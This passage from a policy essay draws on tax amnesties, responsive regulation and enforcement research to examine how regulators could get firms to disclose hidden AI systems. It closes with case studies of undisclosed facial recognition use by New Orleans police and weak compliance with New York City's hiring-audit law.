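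Since 2010, Switzerland has let each taxpayer disclose hidden wealth once without a fine. In 2013 Swiss taxpayers learned that foreign banks would start reporting their accounts in 2017. Baselgia (2023), in *The Compliance Effects of the Automatic Exchange of Information*, estimated that the new reporting accounted for nearly 70 percent of the 155,658 people who used the scheme by 2020. Some also disclosed foreign houses, which the new reporting doesn't cover, so they may have overestimated what officials would learn. People who came forward after reporting began were more often moderately wealthy than those who came forward earlier. The richest evaders may have had better ways to hide their wealth, although Baselgia considers this evidence only suggestive.

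### Quiet disclosure in the United States

The American offshore programme of 2009 was open only from March to October. A former employee of the Swiss bank UBS had revealed that the bank was helping Americans evade tax, and UBS had just agreed to hand over the names of 4,450 customers. Participants owed six years of back tax with interest, a penalty of 20 percent of that tax, and a second penalty of 20 percent of the value of their hidden accounts. In return they escaped prosecution. The usual penalty for deliberately failing to report a foreign account was the greater of $100,000 or half the balance for each violation.

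Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues (2019), in *Taxing Hidden Wealth*, counted how many people living in the United States reported a foreign account for the first time. The number rose from about 40,000 a year in 2005 to 2008 to about 90,000 in 2009. The extra 50,000 people had accounts worth about $100 billion, perhaps a tenth of American households' offshore wealth. But only about 15,000 people joined the programme. The other 35,000 or so began to file the form without admitting that they should have filed it before, which Johannesen and colleagues call "quiet disclosure".

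These figures compare 2009 with earlier years, so something else could have caused part of the increase. But the number of first-time filers hardly changed among Americans living abroad, who usually have ordinary reasons to hold a foreign account. The number reporting accounts in the Cayman Islands rose from about 300 to 4,500. Some of the 35,000 had probably paid their tax all along and didn't know about the form. Many evidently hadn't paid it, because the investment income that first-time filers declared rose sharply when they began to report their accounts.

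People seem to have paid for the programme's protection when they thought the government might already have their names. About 45 percent of participants disclosed a Swiss account, compared with less than 10 percent of quiet disclosers. Cayman accounts, which the American crackdown had not targeted, were common among quiet disclosers and very rare among participants.

The crackdown and the programme together raised between $0.6 billion and $1.2 billion a year in extra tax, most of it from quiet disclosers. But few of these people paid the tax they owed from earlier years. The share of first-time filers who corrected an earlier tax return rose only from about 3 percent to about 6 percent.

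A firm could similarly register an old AI system as if it were new. Suppose the regulator then has a 2 percent chance of discovering the earlier concealment and imposing the penalty of 50. Quiet registration costs 11 plus an expected penalty of 1, or 12 in total, so the firm will join an amnesty only if the entry charge is below 1, instead of below 2.

Quiet registration would show the regulator what a system does from now on, but not what it did before. Losing that record would often be worse than losing unpaid tax. If an employer had secretly used a faulty program to reject job applicants for three years, those applicants would never find out. The regulator could ask firms when they first used each system and penalise false answers, though it would need some way to check the dates.

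### A leak during Colombia's amnesty

Colombia's amnesty ran from 2015 to 2017. People who declared hidden assets or admitted to fake debts no longer owed past tax on them, but had to pay 10 percent of the amount they disclosed in 2015, 11.5 percent in 2016 and 13 percent in 2017. In April 2016 journalists published the Panama Papers, a leak from Mossack Fonseca, a law firm that set up companies in tax havens.

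The leak raised the risk of detection much more for some Colombians than for others, while the entry charge stayed the same for everyone. *Can Wealth Taxation Work in Developing Countries?* (Londoño-Vélez and Ávila-Mahecha, 2019) compares wealth tax payers named in the leak with those who were not. Being named raised the chance of disclosing hidden wealth by 27 percentage points, from a base of about 3 percent. The taxes these people paid more than doubled. The estimate includes the effect of the government's response, because the tax office contacted people named in the leak, and three weeks later Colombia and Panama announced an agreement to exchange tax information.

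Even so, most of the people in the leak didn't use the amnesty. *Wealth Taxation in Developing Countries* (Londoño-Vélez, 2021) reports that of the 1,208 taxpayers the researchers could identify, 453 disclosed anything during the three years. Some of the rest may have had nothing to disclose. People named in the leak made up only about 4 percent of the roughly 12,000 who came forward, so most people must have come forward for other reasons.

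The threat of prison was probably one reason people came forward. Six months after the leak, Colombia made tax evasion a crime punishable by up to nine years in prison, and most of those who disclosed did so between that change and the end of the amnesty. Many had therefore waited even though the charge for disclosing was rising. The approaching deadline may also have persuaded some of them, and the data can't separate its effect from that of the new punishment.

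### Forgiveness as a reason to hide

If firms expect a later amnesty, more of them may hide their systems. Suppose a firm must decide whether to hide before it knows if the detection probability will be 10 or 30 percent, which it considers equally likely. Hiding will cost 8 or 18, an average of 13, so the firm declares its system at a cost of 11. But if it knows it can come forward later for an extra charge of 2, it can hide now and declare only if the probability turns out to be 30 percent. It will then pay 8 in the first case and 13 in the second, an average of 10.5, so it hides.

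A charge of 5 would remove this temptation, because hiding would then cost 12 on average. A firm that had hidden without expecting detection to rise would still come forward, since 11 + 5 is less than 18. A surprise amnesty is therefore safer than an expected one.

In Langenmayr's model, people know in advance what might happen. Some never evade tax, some always do, and some evade until the risk of detection rises and then disclose. Langenmayr proved that if the government sets the charge for disclosing to maximise its revenue and people use the disclosure scheme, more of them evade tax than would without it. The government can still gain overall, because people who disclose hand over bank records that officials would otherwise have to find.

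A survey of German tax authorities suggests that this saving is large. Langenmayr used it to estimate that assessing a case of offshore evasion costs about €22,400 if officials discover it themselves, but only about €2,600 if the taxpayer discloses it. The average disclosure brought in between €38,000 and €51,000 in tax. An AI regulator might save even more, since it would otherwise have to work out what an unfamiliar system does without help from the people who built it.

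Langenmayr then tested whether the American programme of 2009 had increased evasion by comparing Americans' deposits in offshore banking centres with a weighted average of deposits from Canada, Austria, Luxembourg and Sweden. The two had matched closely before 2009. American deposits fell after the programme began, but by less than the weighted average did. Langenmayr concluded that the programme had increased evasion because people expected similar forgiveness in future.

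The data don't fully support that conclusion, because deposit figures don't show whether the owner has declared the money. Tens of thousands of Americans had just disclosed their accounts, and someone who has declared an account in the Cayman Islands has less reason to close it. The euro crisis may also have led people in the three European countries to bring money home. The theory that an expected amnesty encourages hiding is convincing, but this test provides only weak support for it.

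### Repeated amnesties

Each amnesty makes firms more likely to expect another. Suppose new reports from cloud providers have raised the cost of hiding to 13, of which 10 is the expected penalty. If the firm thinks there is an even chance that another free amnesty will arrive before the regulator finds its system, the expected penalty falls to 5 and hiding costs 8 again. The system may be out of date by the time of that amnesty, so the firm could disclose it once it is no longer needed and bear very little of the cost of being seen.

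Studies of tax amnesties have generally found little lasting benefit. James Alm and William Beck followed tax collections after Colorado's 1985 amnesty and found no long-term change. Katherine Baer and Eric Le Borgne, who reviewed amnesties around the world for the International Monetary Fund in 2008, concluded that successful ones were the exception. These studies came before countries began exchanging bank data automatically, so most of the amnesties they covered offered forgiveness without much new risk of detection.

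Argentina shows that an amnesty can succeed even after several earlier ones. Its governments ran five between 1983 and 2016 and began another in 2024. *Revealing 21% of GDP in Hidden Assets* (Londoño-Vélez and Tortarolo, 2025) reports that the amnesties of 2009 and 2013–15 revealed assets worth between 0.5 and 1.3 percent of GDP, while the 2016 amnesty revealed 21 percent, or $117 billion. By then Argentina had signed agreements to exchange information with Uruguay, Switzerland and the United States, where its citizens kept much of their money.

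Detection can't explain the whole increase. Argentines also disclosed domestic assets worth more than 3 percent of annual output, although the government had not improved its domestic checks. It had cut the wealth tax for the following years, which reduced the tax people would owe on assets they disclosed, and it ran a large advertising campaign. The study can't show how many people had hidden money in earlier years because they expected another amnesty.

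People who obeyed the law all along may resent an amnesty and become less willing to comply. Argentina tried to prevent this by exempting "compliant" taxpayers from the wealth tax for three years. To qualify, people had to have filed wealth tax returns for 2014 and 2015 and not used the amnesty. Someone who had filed a false return and kept quiet could apparently qualify too, unless the tax office caught them.

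The resentment could be stronger among AI companies, because they compete. If a company waited for approval and a rival didn't, the rival might keep the customers it won in the meantime. An entry charge low enough to attract the rival probably wouldn't cancel out that advantage. The regulator could offer law-abiding firms lower fees or faster reviews, but it would have to check that they had followed the rules.

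Switzerland handles repeat disclosures more simply by allowing each person only one without penalty. An AI regulator could apply the same limit to each company, but it would have to treat a company and its subsidiaries and successors as one. Otherwise a developer could put each hidden system in a separate company and get an amnesty for each.

Firms also have to trust the government not to use what it learns against them. Argentines disclosed their assets partly because their president had promised to phase out the wealth tax. His government dropped the promise in December 2018, and its successor raised the top rate on foreign assets to 2.25 percent for 2019, from a maximum of 1.25 percent before the amnesty. The higher rate brought in a lot of revenue, but some wealthy Argentines appear to have moved their tax residence to Uruguay. An AI company aware of this might expect a regulator to impose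 stricter rules on whatever the company registered.

### What an AI amnesty could cover

An amnesty for AI could cover systems firms never registered, systems they wrongly judged to be exempt, and incidents they failed to report. It could waive the penalty for concealment but keep firms liable for any harm their systems had caused, so that injured people could still claim compensation. It would also need to exclude firms already under investigation, as the Norwegian and American tax schemes did.

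Unreported incidents are probably the easiest to include in an amnesty, since the company may already have fixed the fault. But a large developer would worry less about SB 53's small fines than about lawsuits, which a regulator's amnesty can't prevent. A legislature would have to keep the disclosures out of court, as Congress did with reports of cyberattacks.

Hidden systems are a harder case, and tax amnesties are a poor guide to them. Alstadsæter and colleagues found that when Norwegians disclosed hidden wealth, the tax they paid rose by about 30 percent and stayed higher for at least four years. But the extra tax came to only about 2 percent of their net wealth each year, and they could keep the rest wherever they liked. They showed little sign of switching to legal tax avoidance. *Offshore Tax Evasion and Wealth Inequality* found a similar lasting increase in the wealth that Dutch disclosers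 declared, with a moderate shift towards legal avoidance.

People who disclose hidden income under a tax amnesty pay what they owe and keep the rest, but a company that discloses an AI system may lose all of it. The regulator may find that the system discriminates, that the company can't make it safe, or that the law bans it. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete the facial recognition models it had built from customers' photographs without proper consent. A company that expects such an order is unlikely to apply for an amnesty, even one that waives all penalties for concealment.

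The owner of a banned system worth 20 loses at least 20 if regulators see it. Even if better detection raised the loss from hiding to 13, the government would have to pay the owner more than 7 to disclose the system. Governments have made such payments for guns. After a mass shooting in 1996, Australia banned many semi-automatic weapons, gave owners time to hand them in without punishment, and paid for roughly 650,000 firearms. Paying for banned AI systems would work less well, because a company that surrendered a model could keep a copy, and other companies might build models hoping to be paid for them.

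If a system is legal but doesn't yet meet the requirements, the regulator could let the firm keep using it while fixing its faults. Suppose a year's grace cuts the cost of being seen from 11 to 9. When detection is about to rise, the firm would accept an entry charge of up to 4 instead of 2. People would remain exposed to the faults for that year, but the regulator would know about the faults and could order the firm to stop using the system if they proved serious.

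Some firms would shut down hidden systems without the regulator ever learning of them. In the earlier example, the firm whose system is worth only 9 switches it off once hiding it costs 13. This ends the danger, but the firm has no reason to describe what the system did unless it fears that old records will expose it. An amnesty could encourage disclosure by also covering, free of charge, systems that firms have already retired.

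An amnesty would work best shortly before regulators gain a new source of information. In the European Union, for example, providers will have to classify high-risk systems from December 2027. If cloud providers had to start reporting their customers' AI systems a year or two later, regulators could offer an amnesty that closed the day before the first reports arrived. Offering it much earlier would bring in few firms, because most would still expect to stay hidden.

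## Responsive regulation: persuasion first, sanctions later

After an amnesty closes, officials still have to decide how to respond to each fault they find in a registered system. If firms expect a fine for every fault, they will show officials as little as they can. Responsive regulation starts with persuasion and moves to harsher sanctions only when a firm does not cooperate. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) bases this approach on game theory and on Braithwaite's fieldwork in coal mining, drug companies and nursing homes.

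### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite arrange sanctions in a pyramid, with the ones officials use most at the bottom. In their example, which might suit workplace safety or nursing homes, an inspector first tries to persuade the firm to fix a problem. If that fails, the agency sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, prosecutes, suspends the firm's licence and finally revokes it. If the firm starts to cooperate, officials forgive it and return to persuasion.

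*Responsive Regulation* gives several reasons for trying persuasion first. Persuasion uses fewer resources than punishment, and mine inspectors who punish every breach will spend more time in court than in mines. Managers also have mixed motives, and many want to obey the law or do their jobs well. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls in the Second World War, concluded that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would probably obey only if the dishonest 5 percent faced a credible threat. A regulator that treats every firm like the worst 5 percent insults the rest and loses their goodwill.

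Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan's *Going by the Book* (1982), which Ayres and Braithwaite draw on, describes how rigid enforcement goes wrong. Firms organise against the regulator and teach each other how to resist it in court. They exploit loopholes, and officials write more specific rules to close them. Inspectors concentrate on simple, visible violations and miss the underlying problem. Managers who expect a legal fight also have good reason to stop volunteering information.

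Persuasion needs a credible threat behind it. A regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air can't use that power for an ordinary breach, so the station can safely ignore its requests. Small penalties alone don't work either. Ayres and Braithwaite criticise the American workplace safety agency for constantly imposing "flea-bite fines" that destroyed cooperation without deterring companies.

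American AI rules have similar gaps. California can impose small fines under SB 53, but there is no licence for it to suspend. The federal government has used export controls to force models off the market, but no federal AI law provides a series of milder penalties to use first. The EU's AI Act comes closer to a full pyramid, since national authorities can issue warnings, impose fines and order a high-risk system off the market.

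An enforcement pyramid can't make firms follow a rule they can't afford to obey. Ayres and Braithwaite accept earlier economists' argument that compliance falls once a standard becomes so demanding that it threatens firms' survival. A firm that expects to break the rule whatever it does has little reason to limit how far it breaks it.

### Why firms cooperate with an agency they will meet again

The political scientist John Scholz provided the game theory in 1984. He imagined a factory that can either work towards the purpose of a pollution rule or evade the rule. The agency can either be flexible about technicalities or enforce every rule to the letter. The table shows how much pollution each combination of choices prevents per year and what it costs the firm.

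| | Flexible agency | Strict agency |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons; $2 million | 125 tons; $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons; $1 million | 75 tons; $3 million |

If a firm and an agency deal with each other only once, the firm saves money by evading, whatever the agency does, and the agency prevents more pollution by being strict, whatever the firm does. They end up preventing 75 tons of pollution at a cost of $3 million, which is worse for both than preventing 100 tons at $2 million.

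The agency and the firm can escape this trap if they deal with each other repeatedly. Under a strategy called tit for tat, the agency starts out flexible, then is flexible if the firm complied in the last round and strict if it evaded. A firm that evades once saves $1 million, but in the next round it faces a strict agency and pays $4 million instead of $2 million, even if it goes back to complying. Ignoring interest, evasion pays only if the chance of another round is below one half.

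This assumes that the agency always notices evasion. If it notices only one case in five, the firm's expected loss in the next round is at most $400,000, so the firm will evade even if it is certain to meet the agency again. In this example, the firm cooperates only if the chance of being noticed multiplied by the chance of another round is at least one half. A flexible approach therefore depends on a high chance of noticing evasion as much as a punitive one does.

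Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky's earlier study of 96 Australian regulators fits the theory. Agencies were more likely to cooperate with firms if they regulated few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors each time and recruited many of them from that industry. A regulator of frontier AI developers could easily meet all these conditions.

A regulator of the businesses that use AI could not visit each one regularly. If 50 inspectors each visited 40 employers a year, and 200,000 employers used hiring software, the average employer would get one visit every 100 years. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that persuasion fails in a one-off encounter with a firm that cares only about profit.

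### Harrington's two groups

The economist Winston Harrington showed in 1988 how a regulator could get more compliance from limited fines by treating firms according to their compliance records. Suppose a rule costs a firm $150,000 a year to obey, and the largest fine is $100,000. If the regulator treats every firm the same, a firm that cares only about money will break the rule even if inspectors come every year.

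The regulator could instead sort firms into two groups. It inspects 10 percent of the first group each year. If it finds a violation, it doesn't fine the firm but moves it to the second group. There, it inspects half the firms each year and fines violators $100,000. A firm returns to the first group once an inspector finds that it is complying.

A firm that keeps breaking the rule in the second group pays an average of $50,000 a year in fines. If it complies there, it spends $150,000 a year for an average of two years, then returns to the first group and spends nothing for about ten years. That comes to $300,000 over 12 years, or $25,000 a year. The firm therefore obeys whenever it is in the second group and never pays a fine.

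But it obeys in only two years out of 12. The regulator could keep firms in the second group for four years on average, which would raise compliance to four years in 14. If it kept them there for much more than five years, paying the fines would be cheaper for them. Firms in the first group also have a stronger reason to obey if being in the second is itself unpleasant, for example because customers hear about it.

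For AI, a scheme like this could reduce the burden of being visible to the regulator for firms with good records. But firms would also want to avoid the second group, and a firm that had never registered could do so by staying hidden. The scheme therefore works best if the regulator already has a list of firms from another source, such as cloud providers' records.

### Escalating penalties for air pollution

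The EPA runs a similar system under the Clean Air Act. Plants with serious or repeated violations become "high priority violators" and face more inspections and larger fines until they fix every outstanding violation. In the working-paper version of *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018) followed 107,705 plants from 2007 to 2013.

| In an average quarter | In compliance | Ordinary violator | High priority violator |
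|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
| Average fine per plant | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |
| Chance of a new violation | 0.3% | 3.2% | 9.3% |

In 2011 a closed valve at a Texas oil refinery caused a leak of benzene and other chemicals, and the refinery became a high priority violator. The next year it had another small release like earlier ones, but the fine was twice as large. It left the list of high priority violators in 2013 after investing twice in pollution control.

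Repeat offenders may get high fines because they committed worse violations, so the fines don't prove that escalation works. The researchers therefore built a model of when plants invest in pollution control and fitted it to the data. They estimated that being a high priority violator cost a plant as much as an extra fine of $10,900 a quarter, perhaps because it hurt the plant's reputation.

They then used the model to predict what would happen without escalation. According to the final version, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), pollution damage would rise by 164 percent if total fines stayed the same. To keep damage at its current level, the EPA would have to collect 519 percent more in fines. The agency never abandoned escalation, so these predictions haven't been tested, but they support Harrington's argument that a regulator can get good compliance with modest fines.

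The findings provide little evidence about disclosure. The EPA learned of some violations from the plants' own reports, but the study didn't test whether escalation led plants to report more or less. A large factory also can't easily hide its existence.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by Esther Duflo and several co-authors, examines how pollution inspectors in the Indian state of Gujarat choose which plants to visit. The researchers worked with the regulator to double the inspection rate for a random group of plants, assigning the extra visits at random. These plants complied only slightly more. The researchers estimated that visits chosen by officials reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random visits would have, because officials had some idea which plants were the worst. Blundell and colleagues note that the extra inspections did not change how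 many plants closed.

This supports giving inspectors discretion, but only over plants they know something about. An AI regulator would know little about the firms it oversees in its first years. Random visits might improve compliance less than visits inspectors choose, but they would show officials problems they would otherwise miss.

### Nursing homes and the fear of punishment

In 1987, after a series of scandals, the Australian government set 31 standards for nursing homes. For *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed the heads of 410 homes soon after their first inspections. They asked how likely the government was to find out if a home kept failing six of the standards, how likely each possible sanction was, and how much it would hurt. They then compared the answers with the homes' compliance.

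Homes whose managers thought detection was likely complied somewhat better. Managers' beliefs about how likely or severe sanctions would be made no clear difference to compliance, even in homes run for profit. This fits the idea that many managers dislike being found out, whether or not punishment follows. But no home had yet faced formal action under the new standards, and managers on average put the chance of detection at 76 percent, which the researchers thought unrealistically high. The findings might not hold in an industry where firms expect violations to go undetected.

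In *Trust and Compliance*, Braithwaite (1994) found that nursing homes improved more when their inspectors trusted the industry. Inspectors may have trusted the better homes to begin with, so the trust may not have caused the improvement. The results also concern the quality of care, so they don't show whether trusted managers told inspectors more.

The interviews offer a small clue about disclosure. Managers could tell the researchers where they thought inspectors had been wrong, but for only 55 of 12,710 ratings did they say the home deserved a worse score because inspectors had missed something. Either inspectors had found nearly everything or managers kept quiet about what inspectors had missed. The study had no comparable homes under a harsher regime, so we can't tell whether the gentle approach made a difference.

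Braithwaite's fieldwork provides the most direct evidence that gentle inspectors learn more. He observed that inspectors who behaved like tough law enforcers got little information, while those who came across as friendly persuaders got information they could later use to be tough. In American and Australian nursing homes, staff gave inspectors a useful tip on almost every inspection. Safety directors at coal mines would take an inspector aside, explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and show him the files.

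This is an observation by one of the theory's own authors, with no count of what each kind of inspector learned. Ayres and Braithwaite say people informed partly because they feared punishment and thought helping would protect them, so an agency that never punished anyone would hear less. An engineer at an AI company might tell a friendly official about a safety test that managers had cancelled, but only if the official could do something about it.

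### Large firms and Australia's competition authority

Allan Fels, who chaired the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission from 1995 to 2003, was known for publicising cases aggressively. Shortly after he left, Christine Parker and Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen surveyed 999 businesses, which they describe as among Australia's largest by number of employees.

In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) used firms' accounts of how the commission had reacted to them at each stage of an investigation, and found little sign that it practised tit for tat. Where it did, they found slight evidence that firms behaved better, but none that their attitudes improved. A more conciliatory version of responsive regulation, based on restorative justice, was associated with better attitudes but not better behaviour.

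Parker and Nielsen (2011), in *The Fels Effect*, looked instead at how firms saw the regulator. Firms that saw it as both strong and fair managed compliance better and had better attitudes towards it. Firms that saw the regulator only as a threat managed compliance somewhat better. Only a minority saw it as both strong and fair. A firm's resources and management style probably mattered more than its opinion of the regulator.

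None of this evidence measures disclosure, but one lawyer interviewed in preparation for the survey complained about the commission's sudden switch from talks to lawsuits: "They lull you into a false sense of security and then they slam you." A company that expects this will be careful in early conversations, even friendly ones. Officials could reduce the problem by explaining in advance what would make them move from persuasion to punishment.

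### Warnings for faults, penalties for hiding

Whether persuasion gets firms to disclose hidden AI systems depends on which breaches officials forgive. In the earlier example, a firm hides its system because registering would cost it $11 million and hiding costs $8 million. Suppose $4 million of the $11 million is fines the firm expects for faults officials would find in its system. If the regulator promises to waive these fines as long as the firm fixes the faults, and the repairs cost little, registering costs only about $7 million, so the firm registers.

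Now suppose the regulator is just as gentle with firms it catches hiding, and merely tells them to register. Hiding costs the firm $3 million in lost business and effort, plus a 10 percent chance of the $7 million cost of being seen. That comes to $3.7 million on average, so the firm hides after all.

| How the regulator treats a first breach | Cost of being seen | Cost of hiding | What the firm does |
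|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for faults and for hiding | 11 | 8 | Hides |
| Warning for faults, penalty for hiding | 7 | 8 | Registers |
| Warning for both | 7 | 3.7 | Hides |

A regulator that wants to see more AI deployment should therefore forgive faults that firms disclose and punish concealment from the start. This fits tit for tat, since a firm that hides something has already stopped cooperating. But the regulator should make an exception for honest mistakes. A small shop that didn't know its scheduling software counted as high-risk has not deceived anyone, so a warning is probably enough.

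### Capture and the role of outside groups

Regulators who deal with the same few companies for years may start to protect them, a problem known as capture. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that the conditions that encourage cooperation also encourage capture, and even corruption. They compare the problem to policing, where bribery is most common in squads that deal repeatedly with the same offenders, such as illegal gamblers. The risk is obvious for frontier AI, where a regulator would supervise a handful of rich companies and might have to hire its experts from them.

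Agencies often rotate their inspectors to prevent capture, but this breaks up the relationships that make cooperation possible. Ayres and Braithwaite would rather bring in a third party, such as a union or an environmental group. This group would have access to all the regulator's information, a seat at negotiations, and the same right to sue or prosecute as the regulator. Companies could try to win over this group too, so rival groups should be able to compete for its place. By 1992 most Australian states had introduced something like this for workplace safety, with elected union representatives who could accompany inspectors and challenge a decision not to act.

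This remedy could lead AI developers to disclose less. A company may tell a regulator in confidence how someone got round its model's safeguards, but it will be more reluctant if a campaign group that can sue it is present. A compromise would be to admit a few outsiders who are bound to secrecy but free to report that the regulator is neglecting its job.

Relying on outside groups is easier where companies use AI on their own staff. A union representative who sees a new program ranking warehouse workers can report it to a regulator that didn't know it existed. But she would need training or expert help to judge whether the program was unfair, and many workplaces have no union.

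### Equal treatment and grave harms

Under responsive regulation, two firms can commit the same breach and receive different penalties because one cooperated and the other didn't. This may favour large AI developers, which can afford to hire staff to make them look cooperative. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that officials could abuse their discretion, and would limit it through appeals to independent courts, legal caps on sanctions and oversight by elected representatives. A regulator could also judge cooperation by whether a firm fixed the fault on time, since that is harder to fake than a cooperative attitude.

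Firms may also take advantage of a predictable series of warnings. Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin argued in 1985 that when enforcement is a negotiation, firms often gain by delaying compliance and bargaining for easier terms. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that inspections and penalties should increase the longer a firm delays. With frontier AI, three months of warning letters could cover the bulk of a new model's most profitable period.

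Some harms, such as a model helping people make a biological weapon, are too serious for the regulator to wait and see whether the developer responds to persuasion. Ayres and Braithwaite want regulators to have sanctions that deter a firm and also sanctions that stop it from operating, with the latter normally used last. For the gravest dangers, an AI regulator could reverse that sequence by making the developer withdraw the model at once and deciding later whether to punish the developer.

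A promise not to punish gives a developer little reason to report a danger if doing so will mean losing a major product. In these cases, the regulator has to rely more on insiders and outside tests. It can still use persuasion earlier, when a developer reports a weak safeguard that nobody has exploited and engineers can repair in a week.

### Firms the regulator has never met

An inspector can't persuade or warn a firm she doesn't know exists. Baldwin and Black (2008) point out in *Really responsive regulation* that research on enforcement has concentrated on how inspectors negotiate with firms on site. The nursing homes were all known to the government, which paid part of their residents' fees, and so were the American factories. Success in those industries doesn't show that persuasion would draw out unregistered users of AI.

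Other organisations can help a regulator that has too few staff or too little power. Braithwaite, on a web page also called *Responsive regulation*, recommends a "pyramid of networked escalation", in which a regulator brings in more outside partners as a firm continues to resist. The most useful partners for regulating AI users might be the companies that sell them the software. A few dozen sellers may supply thousands of employers, so a regulator could deal with the sellers repeatedly, which it can't do with each employer. It could first ask sellers to tell their customers about the duty to register. If a seller refused, the regulator could then require it to hand over its customer list.

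This wouldn't reach an employer that built its own hiring tool with a general-purpose model. The model's developer might know the employer was a customer but not that it was using the model to reject applicants.

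## Hidden use under existing AI rules

Some AI rules have been in force long enough for hidden use to come to light. The best-documented cases involve a police force in New Orleans, employers in New York and the driverless-taxi company Cruise. The rules they faced ranged from an outright ban to a requirement to publish a few statistics.

### New Orleans police

In December 2020 the New Orleans City Council banned city police from using facial recognition, software that identifies people by matching their faces against photographs. The police had told residents for years that they didn't use it, but shortly before the vote they admitted running searches through state and federal agencies. Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city* reports that police had used the technology for years before 2022 although it wasn't allowed. Much of this use came before the ban, so the ban can't have caused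 it.

In 2022, at the mayor's request, the council replaced the ban with a looser ordinance. It allowed police to have a suspect's photograph searched in some investigations and required them to report on these searches every quarter. The council still banned facial recognition as a "surveillance tool", according to the ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group that campaigns against the technology.

By then a private network was offering the police live facial recognition. Project NOLA, a non-profit run by a former police officer, Bryan Lagarde, has about 5,000 cameras on homes, bars and churches. Lagarde added the technology in 2022, and it runs on about 200 of the cameras. When a passing face matches someone on his watch list, an app can alert officers on their phones. Officers signed up individually, and the city had no contract with Project NOLA.

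*New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) reports that the police used these alerts secretly for two years and that the alerts played a role in dozens of arrests. Nobody told the people arrested about them. The department left the alerts out of its mandatory reports and reportedly kept no record of them, and officers rarely mentioned them in case reports. Records that Politico obtained in 2023 showed only 19 requests through the official procedure in about ten months, so a council member who relied on the official figures would have thought the police hardly used facial recognition.

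The Washington Post revealed the alerts in May 2025. The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, had paused them the month before, while the newspaper was asking questions. She then asked the council to loosen the law. Two council members drafted an ordinance, but the council postponed discussing it several times, and one of the two sponsors withdrew it in August, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*.

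Despite the pause, officers were still sending Lagarde photographs of suspects in November 2025, according to emails that the privacy researcher Matthew Wollenweber obtained. In one, Lagarde told a detective that he had "reactivated your account". The department dismissed Wollenweber's complaint, saying these requests weren't a "use" of facial recognition. In December Lagarde said he still sent the police "unsolicited" tips when his cameras spotted someone they wanted, according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* In April 2026 Stanley thought the use was probably continuing, but had no proof that it had continued after November.

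Outsiders still know little about how the system works. The ACLU put the number of people on the watch lists at tens of thousands. Seven months later, Michigan Public put it at about 250. Lagarde may have shortened the lists, or the two organizations may have counted different things.

One argument that the ordinance was too strict is that it discouraged the police from reporting live alerts, since doing so would have meant admitting a breach. They kept figures on the searches it allowed but reported nothing about the alerts. Kirkpatrick wanted live facial recognition, preferably run by the city, and the department might have reported its use if the law had allowed it. The technology was also useful. After ten men escaped from the city's jail in May 2025, Project NOLA used its cameras to find two of them within ten minutes of receiving their details from the state police, which led to one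 arrest.

But the police had also hidden facial recognition before any ban existed, and they hid the live alerts after the council had loosened the law. They wrote their own quarterly reports, and apparently nobody checked these against arrest files. Lagarde says he was open about his cameras from the start, so the council could probably have learned about the alerts by asking him. In 2021, *Neighborhoods Watched*, an investigation by the local news site The Lens, described the city's police surveillance as largely unchecked. A department that is so unlikely to be caught may see little reason to obey even a light reporting requirement.

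The police probably left those particular searches out of their reports because of the ban, and they could do so for two years because no one checked. A looser law would have removed one reason to hide searches, but it would not have helped anyone detect hidden ones. In August 2026 the council voted unanimously to require quarterly public reports on police drones, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). The police could leave flights out of those reports too, unless someone outside the department checks the reports against flight records.

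### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is a much lighter rule. Since July 2023, employers may use certain automated tools to choose among job applicants or staff only if they arrange a bias audit and give notice, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An independent auditor must test the tool every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results.

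The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different races and sexes. If the tool advances 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 45/60, or 0.75. Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool without violating that law.

Few employers published audits or notices. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for them from 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Even among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, only 14 had posted an audit.

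For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours on a longer search, and by November 2024 had found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98 percent of these companies use software to manage job applications, although the law doesn't cover all such software.

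None of these figures shows how many employers broke the law, because the law applies only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use the same program to rank applicants, and the law may cover only one of them. Each company decides for itself whether the law covers its use of the tool and doesn't have to tell anyone, whereas a provider that exempts its own system under the EU's AI Act must at least enter it in a register.

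An employer may have no audit on its website because it doesn't use such a tool, has never heard of the law, thinks its tool is exempt, or is still looking for an auditor. It may also have put the report where nobody can find it, or be hiding a bad result. Employers can also send notices to applicants by email or post, which the students couldn't have seen because they didn't apply for the jobs. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the others should have complied.

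The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York, so the law seems to have led at least one firm to give up a tool rather than hide it.

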